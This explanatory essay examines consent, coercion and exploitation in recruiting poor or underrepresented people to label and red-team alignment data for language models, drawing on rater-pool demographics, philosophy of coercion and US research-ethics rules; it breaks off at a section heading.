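# Consent and coercion in recruiting underrepresented people for AI alignment data

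## Who labels alignment data, who is missing, and why filling the gap raises a question of consent

Companies build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two broad stages. They first train a model on enormous amounts of text, then adjust its behaviour so that, for example, it follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. This second stage is called alignment, and it has long depended on people who compare a model's answers, rate them, or try to provoke bad ones. Their recorded judgements are alignment data. These people are called annotators or raters interchangeably, and the lab, company or researcher who commissions their work is the requester.

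Some groups are underrepresented among annotators, meaning that their share of the people supplying judgements is lower than their share of the people the model affects. The obvious remedy is to recruit more of their members, but some of them are poor or have little other work available, which makes it hard to refuse the job or negotiate its terms. Informed consent requires a person to understand what they are agreeing to and to agree voluntarily. People with few options may not be agreeing voluntarily, so recruiting more of them could improve representation but weaken consent.

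### How the judgements get into a model

The clearest accounts of the procedure date from 2022. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed what five companies had published about aligning their models and found most of the useful detail in the earliest papers. At OpenAI, Long Ouyang and colleagues showed an annotator four to nine answers to one prompt. The annotator scored each answer for quality from 1 to 7, marked faults such as harmful advice or sexual content, and then ranked the set. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, so nine answers could yield up to 36 comparisons. At Anthropic, Yuntao Bai and colleagues used a simpler format in which annotators chatted with a model and picked one of two replies at each turn. Records of which answer a person prefers are called preference data.

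The requester typically uses the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score *r*. Many alignment datasets assume what statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes. On that assumption the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

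P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If nine raters in ten choose A, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is ln 9, or about 2.2. The lab then trains the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. (Many newer systems skip the separate reward model and train on the pairs directly.) The formula does not include any information about who the tenth rater was. Because one set of scores has to serve everybody, it matters a good deal who the raters were.

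Red teaming is deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output so that its developers can fix the fault. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with an assistant and try to get it to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". At each turn they saw two replies and picked the *more* harmful one, and after each conversation they rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers warned them about sensitive content and let them choose topics within their own tolerance. They also left "harmful" undefined, so each red teamer decided what counted. The exercise produced 38,961 attacks, and Anthropic used the reply pairs from its largest prompted model to train a model to score harmlessness. Red teamers' ideas of harm therefore influence how the product behaves, much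 as raters' ideas of helpfulness do.

Researchers use evaluation data to test models. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten raters from a pool of 550 read each short scenario and chose the better of two actions, or neither. The researchers then measured models against these answers.

### From the lab to the annotator

Some preference judgements come from very small pools of people, occasionally inside the organisation that builds the model, but more often labs use intermediaries. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes how a lab contracts with a vendor such as Scale AI, which runs a work platform (Scale's was Remotasks) that offers tasks to people who are not its employees. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4, as quoted by Chalkidis, describe a similar arrangement, in which several data work platforms are "responsible for engaging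 and managing data workers" on the company's projects.

Privacy International, an advocacy group whose evidence here comes mostly from journalism of 2023 and 2024, cites an investigation by The Verge that found Kenyan annotators who worked for Remotasks without knowing that Scale AI owned it. Some did not know what their labels were for, and their projects had code names like "Pillbox Bratwurst". Annotators who know neither the client nor the purpose can give only limited consent, even if they are well-off.

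### The early rater pools

The 2022 teams published some information about who their annotators were. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents these figures side by side and introduces a more varied dataset. The 2022 annotator pools are now out of date, but they shaped the methods that other teams copied.

| | Ouyang and colleagues (OpenAI) | Bai and colleagues (Anthropic) | Ganguli and colleagues (Anthropic) |
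|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Ranking answers | Choosing between replies | Red teaming |
| People in the pool | 40 | 28 | 324 |
| People who gave demographic data | 19 | 28 | 115 |
| White | 32% | 68% | 82% |
| Asian | 58% | 11% | 3% |
| Black | 11% | 4% | 9% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 16% | 4% | 1% |
| University degree | 89% | 71% | 64% |
| Aged 55 or over | 5% | 0% | 16% |
| From the United States | 17% | 100% | 100% |

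The middle column covers only the 28 annotators who supplied more than 80% of Anthropic's feedback, so the full workforce was larger. The percentages make these samples look more reliable than they were. Four per cent of 28 is one person, so this group included one Black rater and one Hispanic rater. Only one of the red teamers who answered the survey was Hispanic, and 209 of the 324 did not answer. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Because the survey was anonymous, Ganguli and colleagues could not connect anyone's background with the attacks they wrote.

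All three pools skew toward people with more education. Ganguli and colleagues report that 66% of their red team had at least a college degree, compared with 32.9% in census data.

The OpenAI column is the exception. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of the annotators whose country is known, together outnumbering Americans by more than two to one. The early pools therefore didn't entirely leave out people from poorer countries. But OpenAI screened candidates largely on how far they agreed with its own researchers about which content was sensitive and which answers were better, though it also wanted people who could recognise speech that was sensitive for different groups. It then gave them guidelines to apply. Annotators chosen and instructed this way probably brought less of their own countries' perspectives to the data than their numbers suggest.

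The skew persists even when contributors are unpaid. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes an effort in which more than 13,000 volunteers contributed alignment data in 35 languages. Half of the data was in English and a fifth was in German.

Requesters who want a broader pool are limited by who has signed up to the platforms. When Kirk and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a British-based research platform, in late 2023, about 100,000 of its workers were fluent in English and lived in the country where they were born. Roughly 70% of them were in the United States or the United Kingdom, and only 32 were in Asia, not counting Israel. All 6,584 of those in Africa were in South Africa, so recruiting a farmer in Malawi would have required looking well beyond the usual platforms.

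### What labs disclose now

The labs' own documents contain little information about who labels alignment data today. Chalkidis found no information about annotators in OpenAI's documentation from GPT-4 onwards. Meta described a multi-step screening test for Llama 2 annotators but did not give their number or demographics. Google wrote that it considers diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain" data work on Gemini, but did not make clear whether that includes preference data. Google gave no information about hiring annotators for its open Gemma models, and Alibaba gave none for Qwen.

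Secrecy is one explanation, but Chalkidis offers more ordinary ones. Companies may have had nothing new to report, their attention had moved to reasoning and tool use, and they had begun to replace human judgements with judgements made by other models. Meta wrote that most of Llama 3's training data was model-generated. Human raters have not disappeared, though. Anthropic still described their tasks in its May 2025 documents for Claude 4.

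In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on what they make public. They contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to submit reports, down from 14 the year before. One of their 100 indicators is whether a company discloses how the people who produce its data are paid, where they are, and what labour protections they have. It belongs to a group of twelve indicators on how companies acquire data, where the average score was 31%. IBM scored 100% in this group, which shows that a company can meet the standard, while Anthropic scored 25% and OpenAI 8%. xAI, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero, so none of them had disclosed enough about its data workers to earn the point.

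*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports that few public datasets have demographic detail as fine as PRISM's. Without that detail, nobody can check whether a pool of annotators was representative, let alone correct it. One exception is the Community Alignment dataset, which *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced. Its 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India compared model answers. The researchers asked them to use their own opinions instead of an external rubric, but still hired them through a commercial data-labelling platform.

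### Cheap labour and representative labour

A requester might hire poor or marginalised people for two different reasons, and treating these reasons as one causes much confusion.

One reason to hire annotators in poorer countries is that they cost less. Privacy International reports that annotators in the United States might earn $10 to $25 an hour for work that pays as little as $2 in Kenya, and that vendors move work to wherever labour is cheaper. One annotator in Kenya had fewer tasks as the work shifted to Nepal and the Philippines. If a Nepali annotator will do just as well as a Kenyan one, the client was not paying for a Kenyan point of view. Such an arrangement may be very unfair, and it only saves the client money. The client could pay more, or hire people with better alternatives, without making the data less representative.

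The second reason is that the requester wants the judgements of that particular group. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends that builders of preference datasets borrow from survey practice by defining the target population, setting quotas, and using several recruitment channels to bring in underrepresented groups. If a lab wants to know how rural Kenyan women judge a chatbot's advice about pregnancy, it can't replace them with graduates in Nairobi or with Nepalis. Leaving people alone when they are in no position to refuse, which is the usual instinct for protecting them, would recreate the gap that the lab set out to close.

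Only this second kind of recruitment creates a real tradeoff between representation and consent. In practice the motives mix. A client can need a group's judgements and still take advantage of the low pay its members will accept. For example, a vendor that needs Bulgarian can't substitute Finnish, yet Privacy International gives rates of $5.64 an hour for expert Bulgarian writers and $23 for expert Finnish speakers. A lab that hired in Manila to save money can also describe its workers afterwards as a diverse pool.

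Learning a group's judgements requires a fair number of its members. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other say yes. A model that swaps the two figures still predicts the correct overall share, 50%, but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. Detecting the error requires measuring the groups separately, and each finer division, say by age and religion as well as sex, leaves fewer respondents in each cell. The case for representation therefore calls for recruiting intensively from small groups, since one Hispanic red teamer, for example, is too few to measure a group's judgements.

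### The tradeoff as five claims

The argument that representation must cost consent needs all of the following to be true.

1. **Groups are missing.** The early pools support this for some groups, above all people without degrees. For current pools the labs have published too little to tell.

2. **Their absence changes the data, and nothing short of recruiting them makes up for it.** This is really a pair of claims. If members of a group would have given much the same answers as everyone else, the gap is harmless as far as the data go. The raters for *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* favoured similar actions across the nationalities, ages and genders recorded, so a difference is not something to take for granted. And if old surveys, reweighting or simulation could stand in for the missing people, a requester could leave them in peace.

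3. **The members whom requesters can reach tend to be poorly placed to refuse or bargain.** Research ethicists would call such people vulnerable, meaning that they have a reduced ability to protect their own interests. Underrepresentation alone does not imply it. People over 55 were scarce in the early pools, and plenty of them can say no.

4. **Their weak position makes their consent defective or the terms unfair.** The previous claim is about people's circumstances, and this one is a moral judgement about them. Somebody with few options may still choose freely and be glad of the work. The charge could be coercion, which is getting agreement by threatening to make someone worse off if they refuse. It could also be exploitation, which is taking unfair advantage of someone, and that is possible even when the person agrees and gains from the deal.

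5. **No affordable safeguard removes the problem while keeping the representation.** If better pay, a real right to stop, or some collective say over the terms would do it, then what looks like a conflict between two values is mostly a bill that somebody has not wanted to pay.

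## When an offer to someone with few options is coercive, distorting or unfair

The claim that a weak position undermines consent or makes the terms unfair combines several complaints, each with a different remedy. An offer might coerce someone, distort their judgement, or be unfair but still sensible to accept. Philosophers drew these distinctions mostly with factory workers and medical volunteers in mind, but the distinctions apply fairly well to annotators.

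An invented case helps to distinguish coercive, distorting and unfair offers. Hawa belongs to a minority that soldiers drove out of its home country. She lives in a camp across the border, with a phone, good English and no income. A data vendor asks her to red-team a chatbot by trying to make it produce hateful material about her own people. In the first version, the vendor pays $2 an hour, and in the second, $20. In the third, Hawa already earns a little by labelling photographs for the vendor, who tells her that it will stop sending her photographs if she turns down the red teaming.

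### Threats, offers and baselines

The modern debate starts with a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who distinguished threats from offers and held that only threats coerce. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* explains that a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they agree.

Whether a proposal makes someone worse off depends on the baseline. Nozick considered two: what would normally happen and what morality requires. They usually agree, as when a robber demands your money or your life. They conflict in his best-known example, in which a slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat each other. When the baselines conflict, Nozick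 used whichever course of events the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat.

Without the vendor, Hawa would be in the camp with nothing, so the $2 and $20 proposals both count as offers on the first baseline. They also count as offers on the moral baseline, unless the vendor owes her something. The vendor may not owe her a home and a living, even if the world does.

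The third version is harder. Hawa expected more photographs, so losing them would leave her worse off than normal. But if the vendor never promised her a steady supply, it isn't obvious that she has a right to them. Under Nozick's rule this is a threat, because she prefers the normal course of events, in which the photographs keep coming.

Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is the other standard reference, set a two-part test for coercion. *Payment in challenge studies*, which concerns volunteers whom researchers deliberately infect, applies it to research payments. To be coercive, a proposal must threaten to leave someone worse off than they would otherwise be, and they must have no reasonable alternative to giving in. The paper argues that payment could hardly ever meet both conditions, since money adds an option and leaves people free to decline. By this test, the first two versions are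 not coercive. In the third, Hawa has no reasonable alternative, because the photographs are all she has. Whether the offer threatens to leave her worse off again depends on the baseline, and Wertheimer used a moral baseline.

Elhauge (2016) avoids this difficulty in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* by arguing that a threat to do something lawful is unlawfully coercive only if it is contrived, meaning that the threatened act would not have happened had no threat been possible. If a client has cancelled the photograph project, the vendor is only warning Hawa that the work is about to run out. If there are still photographs, and the vendor would keep sending them to her if it didn't want to push her into red teaming, the threat is contrived. The vendor's task records would usually show which it was.

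The penalty also has to be bad enough to matter. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, puts this as a threshold *n* on the difference between two utilities, or levels of wellbeing:

u(comply and escape the penalty) − u(refuse and suffer it) ≥ n

A threat is coercive only if the threatened harm is serious enough. A robber's threat clearly qualifies, and a threat to tie someone's shoelaces together unless they pay does not. Cases in between are harder to judge, and Zimmerman isn't sure about a demand for $199 under threat of having ink thrown on a $200 blazer. How serious a loss is also depends on the person's circumstances. If Hawa earns $15 a week from photographs and has no other income, losing that money is a disaster, while a student in London might hardly mind. The same vendor policy can therefore coerce some annotators and only annoy others.

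### Poverty without a coercer

Many people will feel that Hawa has no real choice even in the first version, where nobody threatens her. Zimmerman begins with a dispute about such cases. The political theorist C. B. Macpherson argued that workers without capital are coerced because they have no choice but to sell their labour. Nozick replied that a person who must work or starve still works voluntarily, provided everyone else has acted within their rights.

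Zimmerman rejects Nozick's moral test because you would have to decide whether the whole economic system was just before you could tell whether a wage bargain was coercive, and by then you would no longer need to know whether it was. He thinks an offer can be coercive, but only if the person making it actively prevents the other from having something better. In his example, the owner of an island factory kidnaps a man and leaves him on the beach, intending to offer him a terrible job. Before he does, the owner of the island's only other factory, where the jobs are just as bad, finds the man and makes him the same offer. The kidnapper then makes his own. Zimmerman says both owners exploit the man, but only the kidnapper coerces him.

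Hawa's vendor normally resembles the second owner. It would become more like the first if, for example, it barred her from working for rivals or lobbied the host government to keep refugees out of ordinary jobs.

Joel Feinberg thought an offer was coercive if it left someone no choice but to comply or suffer an unacceptable consequence, whoever had caused the predicament. His example was a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother sleeps with him. Kiener reports that Michael Garnett distinguishes coercion as a wrong that one person does to another from coercion as the bad condition of being so constrained that one has to accept dire offers. Some research ethicists call the second kind structural coercion, and those who use the concept disagree about when it occurs. In a case study of Malawi, *‘Guidance should have been there 15 years ago’*, many of those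 consulted thought that offering medical care to trial participants could not coerce informed volunteers, but others thought it might.

Garnett's distinction seems the right one for Hawa. Her situation is bad in the way coercion is bad, though the vendor has not forced her into it. Withdrawing the $2 offer would do nothing about the camp and would remove one of her few options. But her signature isn't evidence that the vendor's terms are decent, because she would have signed almost anything.

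### Offers that look too good

At $20 an hour, the usual worry is the opposite one, that the money will lead her to do something unwise. *Unduly Induce Us, Please*, in Bioethics Today, lists the conditions for undue inducement set out by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and his colleagues: someone offers a highly attractive good, the offer undermines the recipient's judgement, and the recipient agrees to serious risks that threaten their fundamental interests.

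Any good job satisfies the first condition, and many harmless purchases satisfy the first two. The risk is what makes an offer ethically objectionable. Emanuel's *Ending Concerns about Undue Inducement* (2004) draws the sweeping conclusion that a trial that meets the other ethical requirements cannot unduly induce anyone, because those requirements already rule out a substantial risk of serious harm.

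The argument is good, but it assumes that somebody competent has checked the risks. Research rules require such a check for some studies, but a vendor's commercial red teaming may never have had one. Even a careful reviewer might approve the task for people in general and miss what it would do to Hawa. Largent and Lynch (2017), in *Potential Research Participants' Susceptibility to Undue Influence*, count a person as prone to undue influence when taking part is unreasonably risky for that person, the person knows it, and the review board cannot deal with the risk. Hawa may know that a day of reading threats against her people will bring back what the soldiers did, and she may still decide to put up with it for $20 an hour.

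Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, distinguish three meanings of undue inducement. One is distorted perception of risk, which they largely dismiss because they read the experiments as showing that large payments don't make people overlook danger and may make them warier. Another is concealment, since well-paid trials give people a reason to hide facts that would disqualify them. A lab that recruits by identity faces two kinds of concealment, because Hawa might hide her trauma and someone with no connection to her people might claim to belong to them.

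Al and colleagues are mainly concerned with the remaining sense, in which a payment becomes irresistible to someone who would rather not take part. Such a person may fully understand the risks and still not be choosing freely. They also fear that large incentives would place the burdens of research on poor people. They suggest limiting incentives to €100 until there is better evidence.

### Mutual gain on unfair terms

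To call a deal exploitative is to object to how the parties share the gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) illustrates this with a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. She is far better off than if the seller had never turned up, but worse off than if he had charged a fair price. Wertheimer used cases like this to show that both parties can benefit from exploitation and agree to it.

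Saying what a fair price would be is surprisingly difficult. Suppose an hour of Hawa's red teaming is worth $25 to the lab, and she would do it for anything above $1. The deal then creates $24 of gain. At $2 an hour she gets $1 of it, about 4%, and at $20 she gets $19, or 79%. An even split looks like the obvious standard. If *v* is what the hour is worth to the lab and *r* is the least she would accept, the even split is

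w = (v + r) / 2

which gives $13. Now suppose the host country lets refugees work in the nearby town, and she can turn down anything under $9. The same formula gives $17 for the same work. (When money is worth equally much to both sides, this is also the bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed.) An even split of the gains carries her desperation straight into the wage. It also gives an absurd result for the hiker. If she values her life at $1 million she takes 99.9% of the gain, so she must be exploiting the man with the water.

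Wertheimer proposed a different standard, the price in a hypothetical competitive market where neither side takes special advantage of the other's ignorance or vulnerability. For Hawa, that is what the lab would have to pay an equally skilled member of her community who had other work available. If the lab specifically needs people from her group, and few of them speak good English, that price might well exceed the going rate for annotators. On this view, a lab that wants representation should expect to pay extra for it, and a low wage for scarce knowledge is a sign that something is holding the price down.

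Philosophers also disagree about whether it matters how Hawa came to be poor. Hillel Steiner thinks a $2 wage exploits a worker only if an earlier injustice explains why she will take it. Robert Goodin thinks the source of her vulnerability is irrelevant. Both would object to paying Hawa $2, since soldiers took away her livelihood. Neither view implies that the lab must never benefit from her misfortune. Matt Zwolinski describes a contractor who charges the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down. The contractor profits from a crime but exploits nobody, and a lab could make much the same defence if it paid Hawa a proper wage for knowledge she acquired through persecution.

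### The non-worseness claim

A lab that pays Hawa $2 gives her more than a lab that hires only in Ohio and pays her nothing, yet hardly anyone accuses the second lab of exploiting refugees. Wertheimer called the argument behind this comparison the non-worseness claim. It holds that if you have a right not to deal with someone, then dealing with them can't be morally worse than leaving them alone, as long as the deal benefits you both, they consent to it, and it harms no one else. Wertheimer rejected the claim, but Zwolinski has used it to defend sweatshops.

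Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, replies that the nonworseness claim leaves out fairness. Without its consent condition, the claim would excuse forced labour whenever the workers came out ahead, which nobody accepts. If consent can matter regardless of who benefits, so can fairness. Faraci thinks people move from "this outcome is better" to "this act is no worse", although the first can be true when the second is false. An employer can act wrongly in paying an unfair wage while outsiders still have good reason not to do anything that would eliminate the job. An ethics board that blocked the $2 project might be right that the vendor was acting wrongly and still leave Hawa worse off.

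Zwolinski questions why dealing with someone should create duties that ignoring them does not. He argues that it seems unfair to put more obligations on the party who is already doing more than it has to. He and Benjamin Powell add that workers could waive any such obligations. But Hawa would waive nearly anything for an income, so her waiver is little evidence of whether the obligations were reasonable.

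One could also accept the claim and draw the opposite lesson. If underpaying Hawa is no worse than neglecting her, neglect may be worse than most people assume, as Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Exploitation, Social Justice* points out. That should trouble a lab that avoids recruiting refugees so that it can't be accused of wrongdoing.

For alignment data, though, the argument may not apply, because two of its conditions are doubtful. A clothing company that opens no factory in a poor country leaves the people there as they were, but a lab that releases a chatbot to Hawa's people without finding out what endangers or degrades them may leave them worse off, so it is not clear that the lab has a right to ignore them. The condition about outsiders can also fail, since what Hawa tells the lab may affect the rest of her community.

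### Does better pay make consent worse?

Raising the rate from $2 to $20 answers most or all of the charge of exploitation. But if irresistible payments make consent less voluntary, the same raise weakens Hawa's consent. If both objections are sound, a lab seems bound to commit one wrong or the other.

Al and colleagues' answer is to split payments by their justification. Reimbursement covers expenses, compensation makes up for time and inconvenience, and an incentive is whatever the researcher adds purely to get people to enrol. Participants are owed reimbursement and compensation, so underpaying either can exploit them, but they are not owed an incentive, so capping it does not deprive them of anything they have a claim to.

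This is reasonable for a drug trial, where the volunteer is contributing to a public good, but it fits annotation badly. Red teaming is a job, and employers raise wages for unpleasant jobs because people need persuading to do them. *Good reasons to vaccinate* observes that many people would not go to work without the money. If a fair market wage for Hawa's work is about $20, the whole amount is compensation, with no separate incentive to cap.

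A more basic problem with low pay as a safeguard is that whether people can refuse an offer depends on their alternatives as well as its size. Hawa has no income, so she can't refuse $2 either. Cutting the rate would mostly drive away people who have other options, leaving a more desperate pool.

The conflict is more convincing if she does have another option. Suppose she can scrape by on photographs at $2 an hour and hates the idea of the red teaming, but might well do it anyway because it pays $20. *Ethics of Buying DNA* describes a version of the inducement worry that fits her position, in which paying people to do what they are strongly averse to may fail to respect their values, even if they have judged the risks correctly. Lowering the red-teaming rate to $2 would remove the inducement but bring back the exploitation. The vendor could instead pay $20 for photographs too, and she could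 then turn down the red teaming simply because she disliked it, without earning less.

Fairer pay costs more. A $10,000 budget buys 5,000 hours of work at $2 an hour but only 500 at $20, so the higher rate means less data and fewer people with any work. The tradeoff is between fair terms and quantity, and paying Hawa less would not make her consent any freer.

### Explaining one's own oppression for a fee

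Unlike labelling photographs, Hawa's red teaming requires her to draw on what others have done to her own people. In *Epistemic Exploitation*, Berenstain (2016) uses the title phrase for cases where privileged people compel marginalised people to educate them about the oppression they face. ("Epistemic" means relating to knowledge.) The work is usually unpaid and takes time that could be better used, as when universities rely on scholars of colour for diversity committees and give them no credit for it.

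People can be penalized for refusing as well. In one of Berenstain's examples, a Black woman tells a white stranger not to touch her hair, and a white acquaintance asks why she was so rude. She can explain despite being tired, or decline and risk looking angry and irrational. If she explains, the person who asked often doubts the explanation by default, and she then has to defend it.

Paid annotation lacks the most obvious of these features, unpaid work, although $2 an hour does little to address that complaint. Only the third version of Hawa's case includes a penalty for refusing. Berenstain allows that people can genuinely choose to teach others about their oppression, as long as concern for their own safety and well-being doesn't push them into it. That condition is hard to meet for someone with no income, so their choice may still be structurally coerced.

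The default scepticism fits annotation better than one might expect, because requesters sometimes screen for agreement, as OpenAI did in 2022. Suppose Hawa flags a phrase as a call to violence and every other annotator reads it as a remark about livestock. A quality check based on agreement would mark her down for the knowledge the lab was paying for. Raising her wage would not fix this. The lab would have to treat her disagreement as possible evidence that the others had missed something.

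Blas Radi, writing for Philosophie InDebate, describes a related pressure as epistemic extortion. Institutions ask marginalised groups to help with projects that will affect them and that will go ahead with or without their help. Radi's main example is trans people, but a chatbot due for release puts Hawa in a similar position. She can help, or she can leave the model to learn about her people from someone else. This is not a threat in Nozick's sense if the lab would have released the model anyway, but it still puts some pressure on her, even if the lab asks politely and offers her $20.

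This idea can be taken too far. Neal (2018), in *Epistemic Entrapment*, agrees that Berenstain has identified habits of inquiry worth avoiding but objects that her account creates further barriers. If asking people about their own oppression were wrong in itself, no lab could learn about it from them. Berenstain objects to compelling people to explain their oppression, and she notes that the explanations often exist already and that privileged people haven't bothered to use them. A lab could start by reading what Hawa's community has published, then pay her to explain what it still doesn't know.

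### Whether one person can consent for a group

People can consent only to give up their own claims. Hawa can agree to put up with distressing material, but she can't agree to it for her cousins. Red teaming about a group puts its other members at risk too. A collection of prompts that reliably produce hatred against a minority would help anyone who wanted to harass it. Notes on the accents and surnames that identify her people could help the government that expelled them. A model trained on her answers might also present her opinions as those of her whole people. Berenstain cites an argument by the philosopher Emmalon Davis that listeners can wrong people by giving them too much credibility as well as too little, as when they treat someone as the spokesperson for a group. Paying Hawa $20 doesn't reduce any of these risks, and the other people who share them get none of the money.

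Requiring every member's consent isn't the solution either, because one objector could silence the rest. Hawa shouldn't need the group's permission to talk about her own life. Many groups have no body that could consent on their behalf, and where leaders do exist, they may be the men whose views the younger women want to escape.

The danger to the group is better treated as a risk to third parties, which the requester has to keep low whatever Hawa has signed. The requester might keep working attack prompts private, or ask several of the community's organisations to look for harms before publishing anything. Those organisations could insist on changes or advise against the project, but they could not sign Hawa up for it, and she could still refuse after they approved it.

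## What research-ethics rules say about vulnerable participants, and whether annotators are covered

Medical researchers faced the conflict between representation and consent long before AI developers did. Their early rules mostly protected disadvantaged people from recruiters, and later ones also pushed researchers to include groups they had left out. A review board that applied these rules to Hawa's red teaming would have to consider both protection and inclusion. But often no board would review such a project, because the US rules cover only some of the people who supply data for research and seldom bind private companies.

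### From protection to inclusion

In 1974 the US Congress created a national commission to work out ethical principles for research on people. The commission's Belmont Report (1979) sets out those principles and the history behind them. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, most research subjects were poor patients on hospital wards, while the improved care went mainly to private patients. In the Tuskegee study, researchers watched the course of untreated syphilis in disadvantaged rural Black men. They withheld effective treatment long after it became generally available, because treating the men would have interrupted the project.

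The commission wanted checks on whether researchers were choosing welfare patients, racial minorities or people in institutions for "their easy availability, their compromised position, or their manipulability" rather than for reasons related to the problem being studied. If a study was risky and offered no treatment, researchers should first recruit people with fewer burdens, unless the study concerned the disadvantaged group's own condition. Publicly funded research should not rely too heavily on groups unlikely to benefit from the results.

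The commission also saw that protecting people can be disrespectful. Prisoners should be free to volunteer for research like anyone else, but prison conditions may subtly push them into studies they would otherwise refuse. The commission called this a dilemma and left it unresolved.

Researchers used to exclude children, pregnant women and women of reproductive age from studies because that was the most convenient way to protect them, according to *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (2016) by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). As a result, doctors know less about the diseases that affect these groups, which the council considers a serious injustice.

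The *National Institutes of Health Revitalization Act of 1993* required the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of US medical research, to ensure that every clinical research project included women and that members of minority groups took part in such research. Starting in fiscal year 1995, the codified law (OpenJurist, *Inclusion of women and minorities in clinical research*) barred NIH from approving proposals that did not say how they would comply. A trial could leave a group out if substantial data showed that the treatment affected its members no differently from other people. Congress also restricted the use of cost as a reason for leaving groups out, according to the bill summary in Voteview's *103rd Congress > House > Vote 171*.

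The exception for groups that respond alike has a counterpart in alignment data, where a group's absence matters only if its members would have judged differently. But researchers can't know that without data from the group. NIH's *Inclusion of Women and Minorities as Participants in Research Involving Human Subjects* explains that the law requires researchers to design clinical trials so that they can analyse whether outcomes differ between groups. A token member of each group would not be enough for that analysis.

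Some researchers found fairly harmless ways to comply. The Scientist's *NIH Applicants Adapt to Study Population Inclusion Guidelines* describes investigators who paid bus fares, bought lunches, opened satellite clinics and crossed the country to find participants. Most of these measures remove practical obstacles for people who may be willing to take part. A lab that wanted raters in rural Kenya could similarly pay for phone data, translate the interface into Swahili and keep tasks short enough to fit around farm work.

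The commission worried that researchers would keep seeking out racial minorities because they were close at hand. Congress later ordered researchers to include minorities because it wanted findings that held for everyone. These positions are compatible, because the commission's objection was to choosing people for convenience.

### What boards have to check

The main US regulation is the Common Rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes in its *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). Unless a study is exempt, an institutional review board must approve it and find that the selection of subjects is equitable. If some subjects are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, the study must include additional safeguards. The rule's examples of such subjects include children, prisoners, and "economically or educationally disadvantaged persons."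 An older version also listed pregnant women, as McKendree University's *Vulnerable Populations* shows, but the revised rule dropped them and kept economic disadvantage.

The rule does not specify the safeguards, so institutions write their own policies. The University of Nevada, Reno, in *Research Involving Economically or Educationally Disadvantaged Persons* (2021), calls participation by all socio-economic groups essential but tells researchers to make sure financial gains are "not overly compelling". The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, in *IRB Policy 14.1 Equitable Subject Selection* (2025), asks whether payment might unduly influence disadvantaged people and whether researchers have overprotected them and so denied them the chance to take part.

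The advice on payment could easily hurt Hawa, since cutting her fee from $20 an hour to $2 would not make it easier for her to refuse. The Belmont Report's definitions encourage this mistake. Under them, coercion requires an overt threat, so the $2 offer is not coercive, but an ordinarily acceptable inducement can become undue influence if the person is especially vulnerable.

Under the Common Rule, researchers generally have to tell subjects the purpose of the study and its foreseeable risks. Some Remotasks annotators worked without knowing even what their labels were for. Researchers must also tell subjects that they can refuse or stop without penalty or "loss of benefits to which the subject is otherwise entitled". To apply this wording to Hawa's case, a review board would have to decide whether she was entitled to the photographs.

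Risks to the rest of Hawa's people get less attention. Under the Common Rule, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks, so a board might ignore the chance that somebody would later use what Hawa revealed to harass her relatives. CIOMS, by contrast, requires researchers, sponsors and ethics committees to consider risks to groups as well as to individuals.

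### Prisoners and other people with limited choices

HHS has much stricter regulations for prisoners, known as Subpart C. eCFR's *§ 46.306 Permitted research involving prisoners*, from the government's online code of regulations, permits four kinds of non-exempt study:

- studies of incarceration and criminal behaviour, with no more than minimal risk
- studies of prisons as institutions or of prisoners as incarcerated people, with the same limit on risk
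- research on conditions that particularly affect prisoners, such as hepatitis or drug addiction, after HHS has consulted experts and published a notice
- research on practices that are reasonably likely to improve the subjects' own health or well-being.

The board must also check that earnings and other advantages are not so large, compared with ordinary prison life, that they impair a prisoner's ability to weigh the risks in "the limited choice environment of the prison" (eCFR, *§ 46.305 Additional duties of the Institutional Review Boards where prisoners are involved*).

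Asking prisoners to rank general chatbot answers would not fit any of the four categories, though asking them to judge a chatbot's advice about life in prison might. Exempt research is free of these limits only if it aims at a broader population and includes prisoners incidentally. Subpart C applies only to research that HHS conducts or supports, so it would not cover a commercial scheme such as prison data labelling in Finland.

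A refugee camp is a limited-choice environment too, and a modest wage looks large there. But no subpart is specific to refugees. A board would probably treat Hawa as economically disadvantaged, and the safeguards would depend on the board's judgement.

### Weighing the harms of leaving people out

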